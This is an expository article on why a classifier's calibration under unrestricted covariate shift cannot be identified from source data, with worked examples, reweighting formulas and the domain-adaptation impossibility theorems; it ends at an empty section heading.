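# Why calibration under unrestricted covariate shift cannot be determined without information about the target domain

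## What is calibration, and what does covariate shift change?

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a forecaster gives and how often the forecast events happen. A weather forecaster is calibrated if rain falls on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Machine learning borrowed the idea from meteorology for classifiers, programs that assign each input (such as a chest X-ray) one label from a fixed list (such as pneumonia or no pneumonia). Most classifiers also report a *confidence*, a probability between 0 and 1 that the label is correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hundred predictions at confidence 0.8, of which about eighty should be correct. The paper also describes a diagnostic system that hands a case to a doctor when its confidence is low, which works only if low-confidence predictions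 are often wrong.

Calibration is relative to a population of inputs, so the same classifier can be calibrated on one population and badly miscalibrated on another. Under covariate shift, the population of inputs changes but the probability of each label given an input stays the same.

### Confidence, correctness and the calibration curve

A classifier reports a confidence s(x) on input x. The *correctness function* c(x) is the true probability that the predicted label for x is correct. It can lie strictly between 0 and 1 because two patients with identical X-rays may differ in whether they have the disease. Nobody observes c(x) directly, because each labelled case shows only whether one prediction was correct.

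All the inputs that receive the same confidence form a *level set*. The *calibration curve* gives, for each confidence t, the average of c(x) over the level set at t, where each input counts in proportion to how often it occurs:

m(t; P) = average of c(x) over inputs x from P with s(x) = t

Here P is the input distribution. The classifier is perfectly calibrated on P if m(t; P) = t for every confidence t that it reports.

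The table lists ten invented patients, all at confidence 0.8. To keep the arithmetic easy, c(x) depends only on age.

| Patient | Age group | Predicted label | c(x) | Prediction correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | younger | pneumonia | 0.9 | yes |
| 2 | younger | pneumonia | 0.9 | yes |
| 3 | younger | pneumonia | 0.9 | yes |
| 4 | younger | no pneumonia | 0.9 | yes |
| 5 | younger | no pneumonia | 0.9 | yes |
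| 6 | younger | no pneumonia | 0.9 | no |
| 7 | younger | no pneumonia | 0.9 | yes |
| 8 | younger | no pneumonia | 0.9 | yes |
| 9 | older | pneumonia | 0.4 | no |
| 10 | older | pneumonia | 0.4 | yes |

Eight of the ten predictions in the table are correct, and the average of c(x) is (8 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.4) / 10 = 0.8. If these patients are typical of their level set, the classifier is calibrated at 0.8. Yet 0.8 is too low for the eight younger patients, whose true probability is 0.9, and twice the true probability of 0.4 for the two older ones.

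The *calibration error* is the average gap between s(x) and m(s(x); P) over inputs from P. A finite sample does not yield it directly, as Guo and colleagues point out, because confidence varies continuously and hardly any two predictions share exactly the same value. The usual remedy is to sort the n predictions into bins of neighbouring confidences and compare the averages within each bin. The result goes by the name *expected calibration error*, or ECE:

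ECE = sum over bins b of (n(b) / n) × |accuracy in b − mean confidence in b|

where n(b) is the number of predictions in bin b. Binning tends to make the error look smaller than it is, as Gupta and Ramdas (2021) note in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, since overconfident and underconfident predictions in one bin cancel. A low calibration error is also no guarantee of a useful classifier. Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, give the example of a forecaster that ignores its input and always returns the overall rate of each label. It is calibrated, and it cannot tell one case from another.

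The curve defined above concerns whichever label the classifier predicts, and calibration in this sense is usually called *top-label calibration*. Calibration of a class probability holds one label fixed: among all patients to whom the classifier gives probability 0.8 of pneumonia, 80% should have pneumonia, and likewise at every other value. The classifier in the table fails this test. It gives five patients a 0.8 probability of pneumonia, but their true probabilities average 0.7. It gives the other five a 0.2 probability, but each has a true probability of 0.1. These errors cancel in the top-label curve, which pools all ten patients at confidence 0.8.

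Gupta and Ramdas object to the pooling for this reason. They call the pooled version "confidence calibration" and reserve "top-label" calibration for a stricter condition, under which accuracy must match confidence separately for each predicted label. They examined a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. Among its predictions with confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, overall accuracy almost equalled the mean confidence of 0.545, but accuracy was about 20% for one predicted class and about 90% for another.

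The effect of a shift can be analysed in much the same way for all of these versions. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, prove the same identity for the pooled version, for single class probabilities and for the whole vector of class probabilities. In each case, the accuracy at a reported value is the average true probability over the inputs that share that value, and the versions differ only in how they group the inputs.

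### Source, target and covariate shift

Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer network's average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the two were close in a much smaller and older network. They tested several ways to correct such overconfidence using held-out labelled data. They state that all of these methods assume the training, validation and test data come from the same distribution.

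A predictor's labelled data often come from one distribution, the *source* P, while people use the predictor on another, the *target* Q. Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs (also called covariates) changes from P to Q, but the probability of each label given the input stays the same. The literature usually credits this setting to Shimodaira (2000), *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. Its motivating examples were sample surveys and designed experiments in which the people or conditions observed occur in different proportions than in the population of interest.

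Suppose a second hospital, with older patients, adopts the pneumonia classifier. Younger patients made up 80% of those at confidence 0.8 at the first hospital, but they make up only 20% at the second. The classifier is the same, and an X-ray from a patient of a given age indicates pneumonia with the same probability at both hospitals, so c(x) is unchanged. The average of c(x) over the level set is now 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5, so predictions at confidence 0.8 are right only half the time.

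The *density ratio* w(x) is how many times as often the input x occurs in the target as in the source. If both hospitals have the same share of patients at confidence 0.8, w(x) is 0.25 for younger patients at that level and 4 for older ones. Shimodaira's weights are these ratios, and anyone who knows them can reweight source cases to resemble the target.

Covariate shift does not always damage calibration. Dong and colleagues give an example in which the inputs are points on a line, with the source centred at −0.5 and the target at +0.5. The classifier's probability for a class and the true probability of that class both depend only on the distance from zero. Both probabilities are therefore the same at x and −x, so moving weight from one point to the other does not change the average gap between them. Calibration was much worse after a shift in their tests on real images, where a network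 they had calibrated on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, had an ECE of about 1.5% on ImageNet and about 56% on sketches.

Two other kinds of shift are label shift and concept shift. Under *label shift*, the proportions of the labels change but the inputs within each label look as they did before, as when an epidemic raises the share of pneumonia patients but doesn't change how their X-rays look. Under *concept shift*, the probability of a label given the input changes, as when doctors adopt a new criterion for the diagnosis. The data may not be enough to tell which kind has occurred. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) describes a source and a set of target inputs that fit covariate shift and label shift equally well, with a different error rate for the classifier under each. Covariate shift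 is therefore an assumption that someone has to make based on what they know about hospitals or X-rays.

### Two usages of "covariate shift"

The definition requires the label probabilities to agree for each input, but some inputs that occur in the target may never occur in the source. The *overlap* condition rules this out by requiring every kind of input with positive probability in the target to have positive probability in the source. The *unsupported mass* is the share of target inputs that fall where the source has zero probability. If the first hospital had treated only children, every adult at the second would belong to the unsupported mass.

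Authors differ on whether overlap is part of covariate shift. Garg and colleagues build it into the definition. Park and colleagues state it separately, in a stronger form: they assume that the density ratio never exceeds some constant, and they require the label probabilities to agree only for inputs that can occur in both domains. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, define covariate shift by the shared label probabilities alone. They call overlap "a common strengthening" of the assumption and do not insist on it. (Their letters run the other way, with Q for the source and P for the target.)

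Chen and Xia (2026) explain in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that a distribution determines its conditional probabilities only where it puts some probability. Elsewhere, those conditional probabilities can be given any values without contradicting the distribution, so their average over target inputs can also take any value. The assumption that source and target share a conditional label distribution therefore gives a learner no information about the labels of inputs where the source has no probability.

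The probability of pneumonia given an adult's X-ray is the same whichever hospital takes the picture, but the records of a children's hospital contain no information about that probability. Assuming that it is fixed does not narrow down its value. Estimating it from the children's records requires a different kind of assumption, for instance that the relationship between X-rays and pneumonia changes smoothly with age.

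*Unrestricted covariate shift* is covariate shift in the wider sense, which places no limit on the target inputs. A theorem about it can seem to contradict a theorem about covariate shift with overlap because both settings are called "covariate shift", even though their assumptions differ.

### Identifiable and estimable

A quantity is *identifiable* if the observable distributions and the stated assumptions together fix it uniquely. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, a survey of identification in econometrics, describes the test roughly as whether we would know the quantity if we knew the whole population from which the data come. To show that a quantity is not identifiable, we describe two possible worlds that satisfy all the assumptions and agree on everything observable, yet give the quantity different values. No estimator is then guaranteed to approach the right value, however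 much data we collect, because the data have the same distribution in both worlds.

A quantity that the observed distribution determines may still be impossible to estimate from a finite sample, which gives that distribution only with some error. Maclaren and Nicholson (2019), in *What can be estimated?*, call a quantity *estimable* only if it is also stable, meaning that a small error in the observed distribution produces only a small error in the quantity. A classic example of an unstable quantity, which they trace to a 1956 result of Bahadur and Savage, is the mean of a distribution about which one assumes almost nothing. Adding a one-in-a-billion chance of an enormous value barely changes the distribution but can move the mean as far as one likes.

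The hospital example has the same gap. Suppose the first hospital sees one adult in every billion cases. Overlap now holds, and unlimited records from that hospital would reveal c(x) for adults. But a million records would have only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of including any adults. Ben-David and colleagues use the same device to explain why they do not insist on overlap. Giving each missing point in their examples a very small source weight would make the answer identifiable in principle, but would barely help a learner with a sample of ordinary size.

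The central question about calibration under unrestricted covariate shift is whether the target calibration curve m(t; Q) is identifiable from the source. Suppose we know the classifier and all of P, including how often each source input occurs and the exact probability of every label given that input. We can then compute the source calibration curve exactly. About the target, we know only that it shares the source's label probabilities given the input. This does not generally determine m(t; Q), which is an average of c(x) with weights that come from Q. P fixes neither those weights nor the values of c(x) on inputs that the source never produces.

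## Why can source data not tell us how often a confidence level is right on new inputs?

The target domain may contain the same inputs as the source in different proportions, or inputs that the source never produces. Either difference can change a classifier's accuracy at a given confidence level, and neither is detectable from source data alone.

### The same inputs in different proportions

Suppose a classifier gives confidence 0.80 to two groups of inputs, A and B. The probability that its prediction is right, c(x), is 0.95 for every input in A and 0.65 for every input in B. The two groups are equally common in the source, so the accuracy there at this confidence is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.80. A check against labelled source data will therefore find the classifier calibrated at 0.80.

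In the target, the classifier and both values of c(x) stay the same, but the mix of groups may differ:

| Share of group A | Share of group B | Accuracy at confidence 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.95 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.92 |
| 50% (as in the source) | 50% | 0.80 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.68 |
| 0% | 100% | 0.65 |

Every target in the table satisfies the overlap condition, since all of its inputs also occur in the source. In general, the target accuracy at a confidence level can lie anywhere between the lowest and the highest c(x) in the level set. (If c(x) varies continuously, a target may only be able to come as close to the two ends as one likes.)

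The density ratio w(x) gives the exact size of the change. The target curve is a reweighted source average:

m(t; Q) = (average of w(x) × c(x)) / (average of w(x))

Both averages run over source inputs with s(x) = t. Subtracting the source value m(t; P) leaves

m(t; Q) − m(t; P) = (covariance of w(x) and c(x)) / (average of w(x))

where the covariance is again taken within the level set. Consider the target with 90% from group B, and suppose confidence 0.80 is as common there as in the source. Then w(x) is 0.2 in A and 1.8 in B, with an average of 1. The product of (w − 1) and (c − 0.80) is −0.8 × 0.15 = −0.12 in A and 0.8 × (−0.15) = −0.12 in B. The covariance is therefore −0.12, and the accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.68. Accuracy falls when the target favours the inputs on which the classifier is less reliable, and it rises when the target favours the others.

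With unlimited labelled source data, we could at least learn the two values 0.95 and 0.65, and therefore the range of possible target accuracies. We cannot learn even that range from a *reliability diagram*, the usual plot of accuracy against confidence. The diagram would show an accuracy of 0.80 if every input had c(x) = 0.80, and the target accuracy would then be 0.80 under any reweighting. It would also show 0.80 if the classifier were always right on 80% of these inputs and always wrong on the rest, but the target accuracy could then be anything from 0 to 1.

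How far a shift can move the curve thus depends on how much c(x) varies among inputs with the same confidence. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) studies this variation under the name *grouping loss*. It gives the example of a calibrated classifier that assigns a group of people a 0.6 probability of cancer. Everyone in one part of the group might have cancer, while only 20% of those in another part do. At a clinic that saw only patients like those in the second part, the risk estimate would be three times the actual rate.

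Grouping loss is one of three parts of a classifier's expected error under a standard scoring rule. For squared error, the parts are the miscalibration, the grouping loss (the variance of c(x) within level sets), and the randomness that would remain even if every c(x) were known. For groups A and B in the source, these are 0, 0.0225 and 0.1375. They add up to 0.16, which would also be the classifier's expected squared error if c(x) were 0.80 for every input. The harmless case and the vulnerable one therefore have the same calibration error and the same overall squared error, so neither measure can be used to tell them apart.

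Measuring the variance directly would require knowing c(x) for individual inputs. Perez-Lebel and colleagues instead divide a level set into regions and compare the accuracy in each. This gives a lower bound on the variance, because it misses variation within each region. They found grouping loss in pre-trained vision and language networks.

In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) examined twelve language models on four benchmarks. They trained a map of the inputs that places examples with similar calibration errors close together. They then averaged the difference between outcome and confidence among neighbours to find regions where a model is overconfident or underconfident. In one example, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B predicted which of two responses a human judge preferred. Its reliability diagram suggested only moderate miscalibration, but the separate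 regions had much larger errors in opposite directions.

In 18 of the 48 model-benchmark pairs, calibration error in the worse region was at least 0.06 higher than the overall error. The worse region held 41% of the test examples on average in those 18 pairs, so the higher error was not confined to rare inputs. The measurements for each benchmark come from a single distribution. They show that a shift towards the worse region could make calibration considerably worse, but not whether real shifts do this.

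Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, simulated a shift of this kind. They drew source and target inputs from two bell-shaped distributions with different spreads, and the probability of the positive class depended on the input in the same way in both. They trained a small network that did not capture this relationship well, then recalibrated it on source data with isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing curve from raw scores to observed frequencies. Among inputs to which the recalibrated network gave a probability of 0.7 to 0.8, between 70% and 80% were positive in the source, but nearly 100% were in the target. They also point out that recalibrating on source data can worsen a classifier's calibration on the target.

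### Inputs that the source never produces

Now add a group C, which is absent from the source and also receives confidence 0.80. Suppose it makes up half of the target's level set, and that A and B share the other half equally. The target accuracy is then

0.25 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.65 + 0.5 × c(C) = 0.40 + 0.5 × c(C)

where c(C) is the accuracy in group C. Covariate shift puts no constraint on c(C), as Chen and Xia's argument implies. The accuracy in group C can be anything from 0 to 1, so the target accuracy at confidence 0.80 can be anything from 0.40 to 0.90.

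Suppose a share u of the target inputs at a given confidence level lies outside the source's support, and the classifier's accuracy on the rest is a. The target accuracy at that level then lies between (1 − u) × a and (1 − u) × a + u. The width of this interval is u, however much source data we have. Under unrestricted covariate shift, u can be as large as 1, in which case the interval runs from 0 to 1.

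With only groups A and B, knowing the mix of groups in the target would settle the question, because we can measure the accuracy in each group from the source data. With group C, the answer remained uncertain even though the calculation above used the exact mix.

Garg and colleagues prove the general version for overall accuracy. They assume that we know the whole source distribution and the distribution of target inputs. They show that the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is identifiable if and only if these distributions and the assumptions about the shift determine a unique probability for each label given each target input. Covariate shift meets this requirement exactly when there is overlap. In this sense, predicting accuracy is as hard as finding the best possible classifier, because both require the label probabilities on the target.

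### Two worlds with identical source data

The argument about group C can be made by comparing two possible worlds, one where the classifier is always right on group C and one where it is always wrong. Everything else is the same in both, including the classifier, the source, and the mix of inputs in the target.

No source example comes from group C, so a labelled source dataset of any size is equally probable in both worlds. An algorithm that uses such a dataset to estimate the target accuracy at confidence 0.80 must therefore return the same estimate in both worlds, or the same distribution of estimates if it makes random choices. The correct answers, 0.90 and 0.40, are 0.50 apart, so any estimate is off by at least 0.25 in at least one world. Adding unlabelled target inputs would not help in this example, because their distribution is also the same in both worlds.

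An algorithm also cannot guarantee calibration by replacing the confidences with safer ones without estimating anything. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) includes a lemma showing that the calibration error is never smaller than the gap between overall accuracy and mean confidence, because averaging can only cancel errors. Whatever new confidences the algorithm assigns, their mean over these target inputs is the same in both worlds, while the accuracy is 0.90 in one and 0.40 in the other. The mean must differ from one of these accuracies by at least 0.25, so the calibration error among these inputs is at least 0.25 in one of the worlds. This assumes that the algorithm keeps the predicted labels, since with two labels, predicting by a fair coin flip and reporting confidence 0.5 is calibrated on any inputs.

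Afrin and Shihab use a similar pair of worlds in their study of language models that grade other models' answers. Their target consists of a single input, and the probability that its label is positive is 1/4 in one world and 3/4 in the other. A procedure given labelled source data and unlabelled target data returns the same number in both worlds, so its error is at least 1/4 in one of them. Their theorem allows the label probabilities for a given input to differ between source and target, which is not allowed under covariate shift. But if the target input never occurs in the source, both worlds are cases of covariate shift and the same proof applies. Replacing 1/4 and 3/4 with 0 and 1 raises the unavoidable error to 1/2.

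With overlap, we can build a different pair of worlds, in which the target contains 90% A or 90% B. The source data are again identical, so any estimate of the target accuracy at confidence 0.80 is off by at least 0.12 in one of the two. This time, an algorithm that is free to change the confidences can avoid this problem. If it has learned from the source that the accuracy is 0.95 in A and 0.65 in B, it can report those numbers instead of 0.80 and be calibrated in both worlds without knowing which one it is in.

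Some summary statistics from the target can also be the same whether calibration is good or bad. Afrin and Shihab describe a grader that gives half of all answers a 0.25 probability of being correct and the other half 0.75. It is calibrated on the source. On one target, the probabilities are still accurate. On another, 75% of the answers scored 0.25 are correct, but only 25% of those scored 0.75 are. Both targets have the same distribution of scores, and half of all answers are correct on each, but the calibration error is 0 on the first and 0.5 on the second.

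Such a reversal can happen under covariate shift with overlap. Suppose the answers scored 0.25 are of two kinds, one always wrong and the other always right. If the always-wrong kind makes up 75% of these answers in the source but only 25% in the target, accuracy at that score rises from 25% to 75%. The opposite change among answers scored 0.75 lowers their accuracy from 75% to 25%. No density ratio in this example exceeds 3, so even a fairly modest shift can make a perfectly calibrated grader badly miscalibrated at both scores.

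### Which predictors stay calibrated under every reweighting?

For any given source, many different predictors are calibrated. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, characterise all of them for problems with two labels, where the predictor reports the probability of one label. A predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when it sorts the inputs into groups and reports how often that label occurs in each group. Each input can be its own group, so that the predictor reports the true probability for each, or all inputs can form a single group, so that it always reports the overall rate.

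Only the first extreme survives every shift that respects overlap. Stated for confidence in the predicted label:

*A predictor is calibrated under every target that overlaps the source if and only if s(x) = c(x) for almost every source input.*

"Almost every" allows exceptions on a set of inputs that has probability zero in the source. These exceptions cannot matter here because, under overlap, the set also has probability zero in the target.

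One direction of the proof assumes that s(x) = c(x) for every input x. Every input in the level set at t then has c(x) = t, and any weighted average of these values is also t, so the predictor is calibrated whatever the weights. Pampari and Ermon note that, in their simulation, a network able to learn the true relationship would have been calibrated on both source and target.

For the other direction, suppose that s(x) and c(x) differ on a set of inputs with positive source probability. We can then find a target on which the predictor is miscalibrated:

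1. There must be some margin ε > 0 such that c(x) is at least s(x) + ε, or at most s(x) − ε, on a set of positive probability. Otherwise the set where the two differ would be a union of countably many sets of probability zero, one for each margin 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and would itself have probability zero.
2. Take the case where c(x) ≥ s(x) + ε on a set U with source probability P(U) > 0. Let the target be the source restricted to U. Its density ratio is 1/P(U) on U and 0 elsewhere, so every target input also occurs in the source.
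3. In this target, every input with confidence t has c(x) ≥ t + ε. The average over the level set is therefore at least t + ε, and the predictor is underconfident by at least ε at every confidence it reports.
4. If instead c(x) ≤ s(x) − ε on a set of positive probability, restricting the source to that set gives a target on which the predictor is overconfident by at least ε.

For groups A and B, U is group A and ε is 0.15. At confidence 0.80, restricting the source to A raises the accuracy to 0.95, and restricting it to B lowers the accuracy to 0.65.

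Calibration also breaks on milder targets than these, which may look artificial because they leave out a large part of the source. Suppose the predictor is calibrated on the source, and the target draws a share λ of its inputs from the full source and the rest from U. The average of c(x) − s(x) is zero on the source and at least ε on U, so it is at least (1 − λ) × ε on the mixture. By the lemma of Afrin and Shihab, the calibration error is at least this large. Every mixture with λ below 1 therefore breaks calibration, though the error is small when λ is close to 1.

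The same construction gives the worst case. Over all targets that overlap the source, the calibration error can get arbitrarily close to the largest gap between s(x) and c(x) but cannot exceed it. This gap is 0.15 for groups A and B. For the cancer-risk classifier with subgroups at 100% and 20%, it is 0.40, even though the classifier's calibration error on the source is zero.

Research on *prediction sets* has a close parallel. Instead of one label and a confidence, these methods return a set of labels that should contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. *Coverage* is how often the set contains the true label. Coverage at every individual input implies coverage under any covariate shift, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, and it is strictly stronger than coverage under one particular shift. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*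 (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) states that coverage is exact at every input if and only if the average coverage error is zero under every reweighting of the inputs.

Earlier theorems show that no method can guarantee exact coverage at every input from a finite sample without assumptions about the data. Gibbs and colleagues start from this result, so they require coverage only under a chosen class of reweightings. The counterpart for calibration is multicalibration. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) shows that multicalibration over a rich enough class brings a predictor close to the true probabilities.

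To be calibrated under every reweighting, a predictor must give the true probability for almost every source input, which is far more than calibration on the source requires. Even then, its calibration is guaranteed only for targets whose inputs the source covers. A predictor could match c(x) everywhere in groups A and B and still be badly wrong about group C, and we could not detect the error from source data.

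### When does a shift leave calibration intact?

A predictor that would lose calibration under some shifts may still stay calibrated under a particular one. Dong and colleagues give the exact condition for this in a theorem they call the *expectation consistency condition*. For top-label calibration, it states that the accuracy at a given confidence is the same in source and target if and only if the average of c(x) over the inputs with that confidence is the same under the source and target weights.

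By the law of total probability, the accuracy at confidence t is the average, over the inputs that receive t, of the probability of being right given both the input and the confidence. The confidence is a function of the input, so it adds no information once we know the input, and this probability is c(x). Under covariate shift, c(x) is the same function in both domains. The accuracies at t in the two domains are therefore equal exactly when the average of c(x) over the inputs that receive t is the same in both.

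Under overlap, the condition holds when the density ratio w(x) and c(x) have zero covariance within the level set. The source and target inputs can still look different. If the condition holds at every confidence the predictor reports on the target, its calibration curve there is the same as on the source, so a predictor that was calibrated on the source stays calibrated. Dong and colleagues turn the condition into a training loss, which needs unlabelled inputs from the target.

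In the symmetric example, where the source is centred at −0.5 and the target at +0.5, the classifier gives the first of two classes a probability of 1 − 0.25x², and the true probability is 1 − 0.5|x|. (Inputs must stay between −2 and 2 for both formulas to give valid probabilities.) The classifier reports 0.75 only at x = −1 and x = +1, where the true probability is 0.5. About 73% of the source inputs at this confidence lie at −1, compared with 27% of the target inputs, but the accuracy is 0.5 in both domains, so the classifier is overconfident by 0.25 both before and after the shift. Since the target is a mirror image of the source, each confidence is also equally common in both, and the calibration error does not change.

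This result depends on the true probability being symmetric. A symmetric classifier is not enough, although Dong and colleagues remark that the same happens whenever either the classifier's curve or the true probability's curve is symmetric. If the true probability were 0.9 at −1 and 0.6 at +1, the accuracy at confidence 0.75 would fall from about 0.82 in the source to about 0.68 in the target.

Calibration error can change even when the calibration curve does not, because the error also depends on how often each confidence occurs. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) illustrates this with a simulation. Its inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the true probability of the positive class is 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The model's probabilities, given by 1/(1 + e^(−5x)), are too extreme. Each reported probability belongs to a single input, so reweighting the inputs cannot alter the curve.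 But the gap between the two formulas is zero at x = 0 and about 0.30 at x = 0.5, where the model reports 0.92 and the true probability is 0.62. The expected calibration error (ECE) therefore varied widely as the simulation moved the centre of the inputs from one end of the range to the other. If a predictor is perfectly calibrated at every confidence, changing only how often each confidence occurs leaves its error at zero.

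A classifier can stay calibrated even when the target includes inputs that the source never produces. If the accuracy in group C happens to be 0.80, the target with half its inputs from C has an accuracy of 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.80, so the classifier is still calibrated at that level.

Source data cannot show whether calibration happens to carry over to the target domain, because the expectation consistency condition compares an average under source weights with an average under target weights, and source data determine only the first.

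## What do the impossibility theorems for domain adaptation prove, and do they cover calibration?

*Domain adaptation* uses labelled data from a source domain to build a classifier for a different target domain. Ben-David and colleagues asked which assumptions about the two domains make this possible. Their theorems concern classification error and do not mention calibration, but with a few changes the proofs also apply to calibration.

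In their setting, a learning algorithm receives a labelled sample from the source and an unlabelled sample of target inputs, and returns a classifier. It succeeds if the classifier's error on the target is close to that of the best classifier in a fixed class H of classifiers. A set of assumptions *suffices* if a single algorithm succeeds with high probability on every pair of domains that satisfies them. The sample sizes may depend on the accuracy and certainty we want, but not on the pair.

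The paper examines three assumptions. One is covariate shift, without overlap. Another is that the two input distributions are similar. To measure this, take any two classifiers in H and let A be the set of inputs on which they disagree. The *divergence* is twice the largest difference between the source and target probabilities of such a set:

d(P, Q) = 2 × maximum over sets A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

The paper's examples use *threshold classifiers*, which give label 1 to every number below some cutoff and label 0 to the rest. Two of these classifiers give different labels only to inputs between their cutoffs, so the divergence is small if every interval contains nearly the same share of source inputs as of target inputs. Unlabelled samples are enough to estimate the divergence.

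The third assumption is that some classifier in H does well in both domains. The *joint error* is

λ = minimum over classifiers h in H of (source error of h + target error of h)

An earlier theorem from 2006, by Ben-David and other co-authors, explains the interest in these two quantities. For every classifier h in H,

target error of h ≤ source error of h + λ + d(P, Q)

The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) outlines the proof. Let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the share of target inputs on which h and h* disagree. That share is at most the share of source inputs on which they disagree plus the divergence. The source share is at most the source error of h plus the source error of h*. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

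If λ and the divergence are both small, minimising the source error should also give a small target error. The 2010 paper examines whether assuming covariate shift can replace either condition.

### A target that closely resembles the source

The inputs are twelve evenly spaced points on a line, numbered 0 to 11. The source is uniform over the six odd-numbered points, all with label 0. The target is uniform over the six even-numbered points, all with label 1. Covariate shift holds because the domains share no inputs, so no input has conflicting label probabilities.

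Thresholds can hardly tell the two domains apart. The points alternate, so any interval contains at most one more point from one domain than from the other. The divergence is therefore 2/6, and it would be 0.002 with 1,000 points in each domain. Each domain is also easy on its own, since some threshold labels it perfectly. But a threshold that is right on every source point predicts 0 on every target point except possibly the first, so its target error is at least 5/6. The joint error λ is also 5/6, or 0.999 with 1,000 points in each domain. (Ben-David and colleagues give the divergence as the spacing ξ between points and the joint error as 1 − ξ, which is right up to a constant factor in ξ.)

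This example defeats an algorithm that simply minimises source error. Theorem 2 of the paper extends the failure to every algorithm:

1. Keep the same source and the same target inputs, and consider two worlds. In one, every target label is 1. In the other, every target label is 0. Both satisfy covariate shift.
2. The labelled source sample has the same distribution in both worlds, and so does the unlabelled target sample. This is true for samples of any size.
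3. Suppose the algorithm returns some classifier. Each target input to which it gives label 0 is an error in the first world, and each to which it gives label 1 is an error in the second. The two target errors add up to exactly 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more.
4. Every possible pair of samples thus leads to an error of at least 1/2 in one world or the other. One of the worlds must account for at least half of the probability. In that world, the algorithm has an error of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2.

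Since some threshold makes no errors on the target in each world, the algorithm is far from the best classifier in the class. The theorem covers any class H with a finite VC dimension over an infinite set of inputs. (The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the classifiers in H can label in every possible way.)

The algorithm fails however many unlabelled target inputs it receives. Those inputs show exactly where the target lies, but the two worlds differ only in the labels, so even unlimited data from both samples would not identify the target labels.

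The earlier example had the same structure, since the inputs in group C were absent from the source. Ben-David and colleagues add that the missing inputs need not be unusual. In their construction, every target input lies right next to a source input, but the learner still has no information about the target input's label. Proximity would help only if nearby inputs had similar labels, which covariate shift does not require.

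### Two classifiers that agree on most of the source

Theorem 1 of the paper shows that covariate shift and a small joint error are not enough for domain adaptation either. Its proof was developed from two examples about reweighting source data to resemble the target.

Suppose the source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the target inputs from 0.9 to 1. Source labels are 1 below 0.7, 0 from 0.7 to 0.9, and 1 above 0.9. The best threshold for the source predicts 1 below 0.7 and 0 above it, so it is wrong only on the top tenth of the source inputs. Under covariate shift, the target labels in that range must also be 1, so this threshold is wrong on every target input. Reweighting solves the problem completely, because it gives weight only to the source examples above 0.9, all of which have label 1.

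In the second example, the target labels are all 0 and everything else is the same. The best threshold for the source now classifies every target input correctly, and reweighting produces a classifier that is always wrong. The algorithm receives the same data in both examples, so the data cannot determine whether it should reweight.

The second example violates covariate shift, because inputs above 0.9 have label 1 in the source and label 0 in the target. The proof of Theorem 1 fixes this by using the alternating points again. Above 0.9, source inputs now lie only on the odd points of a fine grid, and target inputs only on the even ones. No target input occurs in the source, so covariate shift allows either labelling of the target.

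The joint error is small in both worlds. If the target labels are all 1, the classifier that always predicts 1 is wrong on 20% of the source and none of the target. If they are all 0, the threshold at 0.7 is wrong on 10% of the source and none of the target. Narrowing the top segment makes both source error rates as small as we like. Each world therefore has a good joint classifier, but the two classifiers disagree on every target input, and the algorithm's data do not determine which one is correct.

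Reweighting is sound under covariate shift with overlap, where only the first example is possible. The grid version shows that checking overlap by appearance can be misleading, because the weighted source sample can match the target in every interval even when the two share no inputs.

### Which pair of assumptions suffices

| Assumptions | Sufficient? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift and small joint error | No | Two good joint classifiers can disagree on the whole target |
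| Covariate shift and small divergence | No | Target labels can be the opposite of those at neighbouring source points |
| Small divergence and small joint error | Yes | The 2006 bound limits the target error |

Ben-David and colleagues conclude that the covariate shift assumption is "in a sense irrelevant" in this setting. It cannot replace either of the other two assumptions, and it adds nothing when both hold.

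The successful pair of assumptions works because each assumption rules out one of the pairs of worlds above. In Theorem 2, λ is 0 in the world where all labels are 0, because a single threshold is right everywhere, and λ is close to 1 in the other world. If we can assume that λ is small, we can therefore rule out the second world. The divergence assumption plays the same role in Theorem 1, where the interval above 0.9 contains all of the target and only a tenth of the source.

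However, nobody can check that λ is small without target labels. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) tabulates the main learning bounds for domain adaptation, and most of them also contain a term that cannot be estimated from the available data. The survey also lists two later impossibility theorems from 2019 about the same three assumptions, and a hardness result by Ben-David and Urner (2012) on how much data adaptation requires.

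Some later bounds replace λ with the average difference between the source and target label probabilities. By Chen and Xia's argument, this difference has no definite value when some target inputs never occur in the source, as on the grid. This holds even under covariate shift, where one might expect the difference to be zero.

*From Approximation to Emergence* describes another response, *testable learning with distribution shift*, in which an algorithm sees the same two samples and must either return an accurate predictor or reject the target sample. Such an algorithm would have to reject the targets in both theorems.

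### Carrying the proof over to calibration

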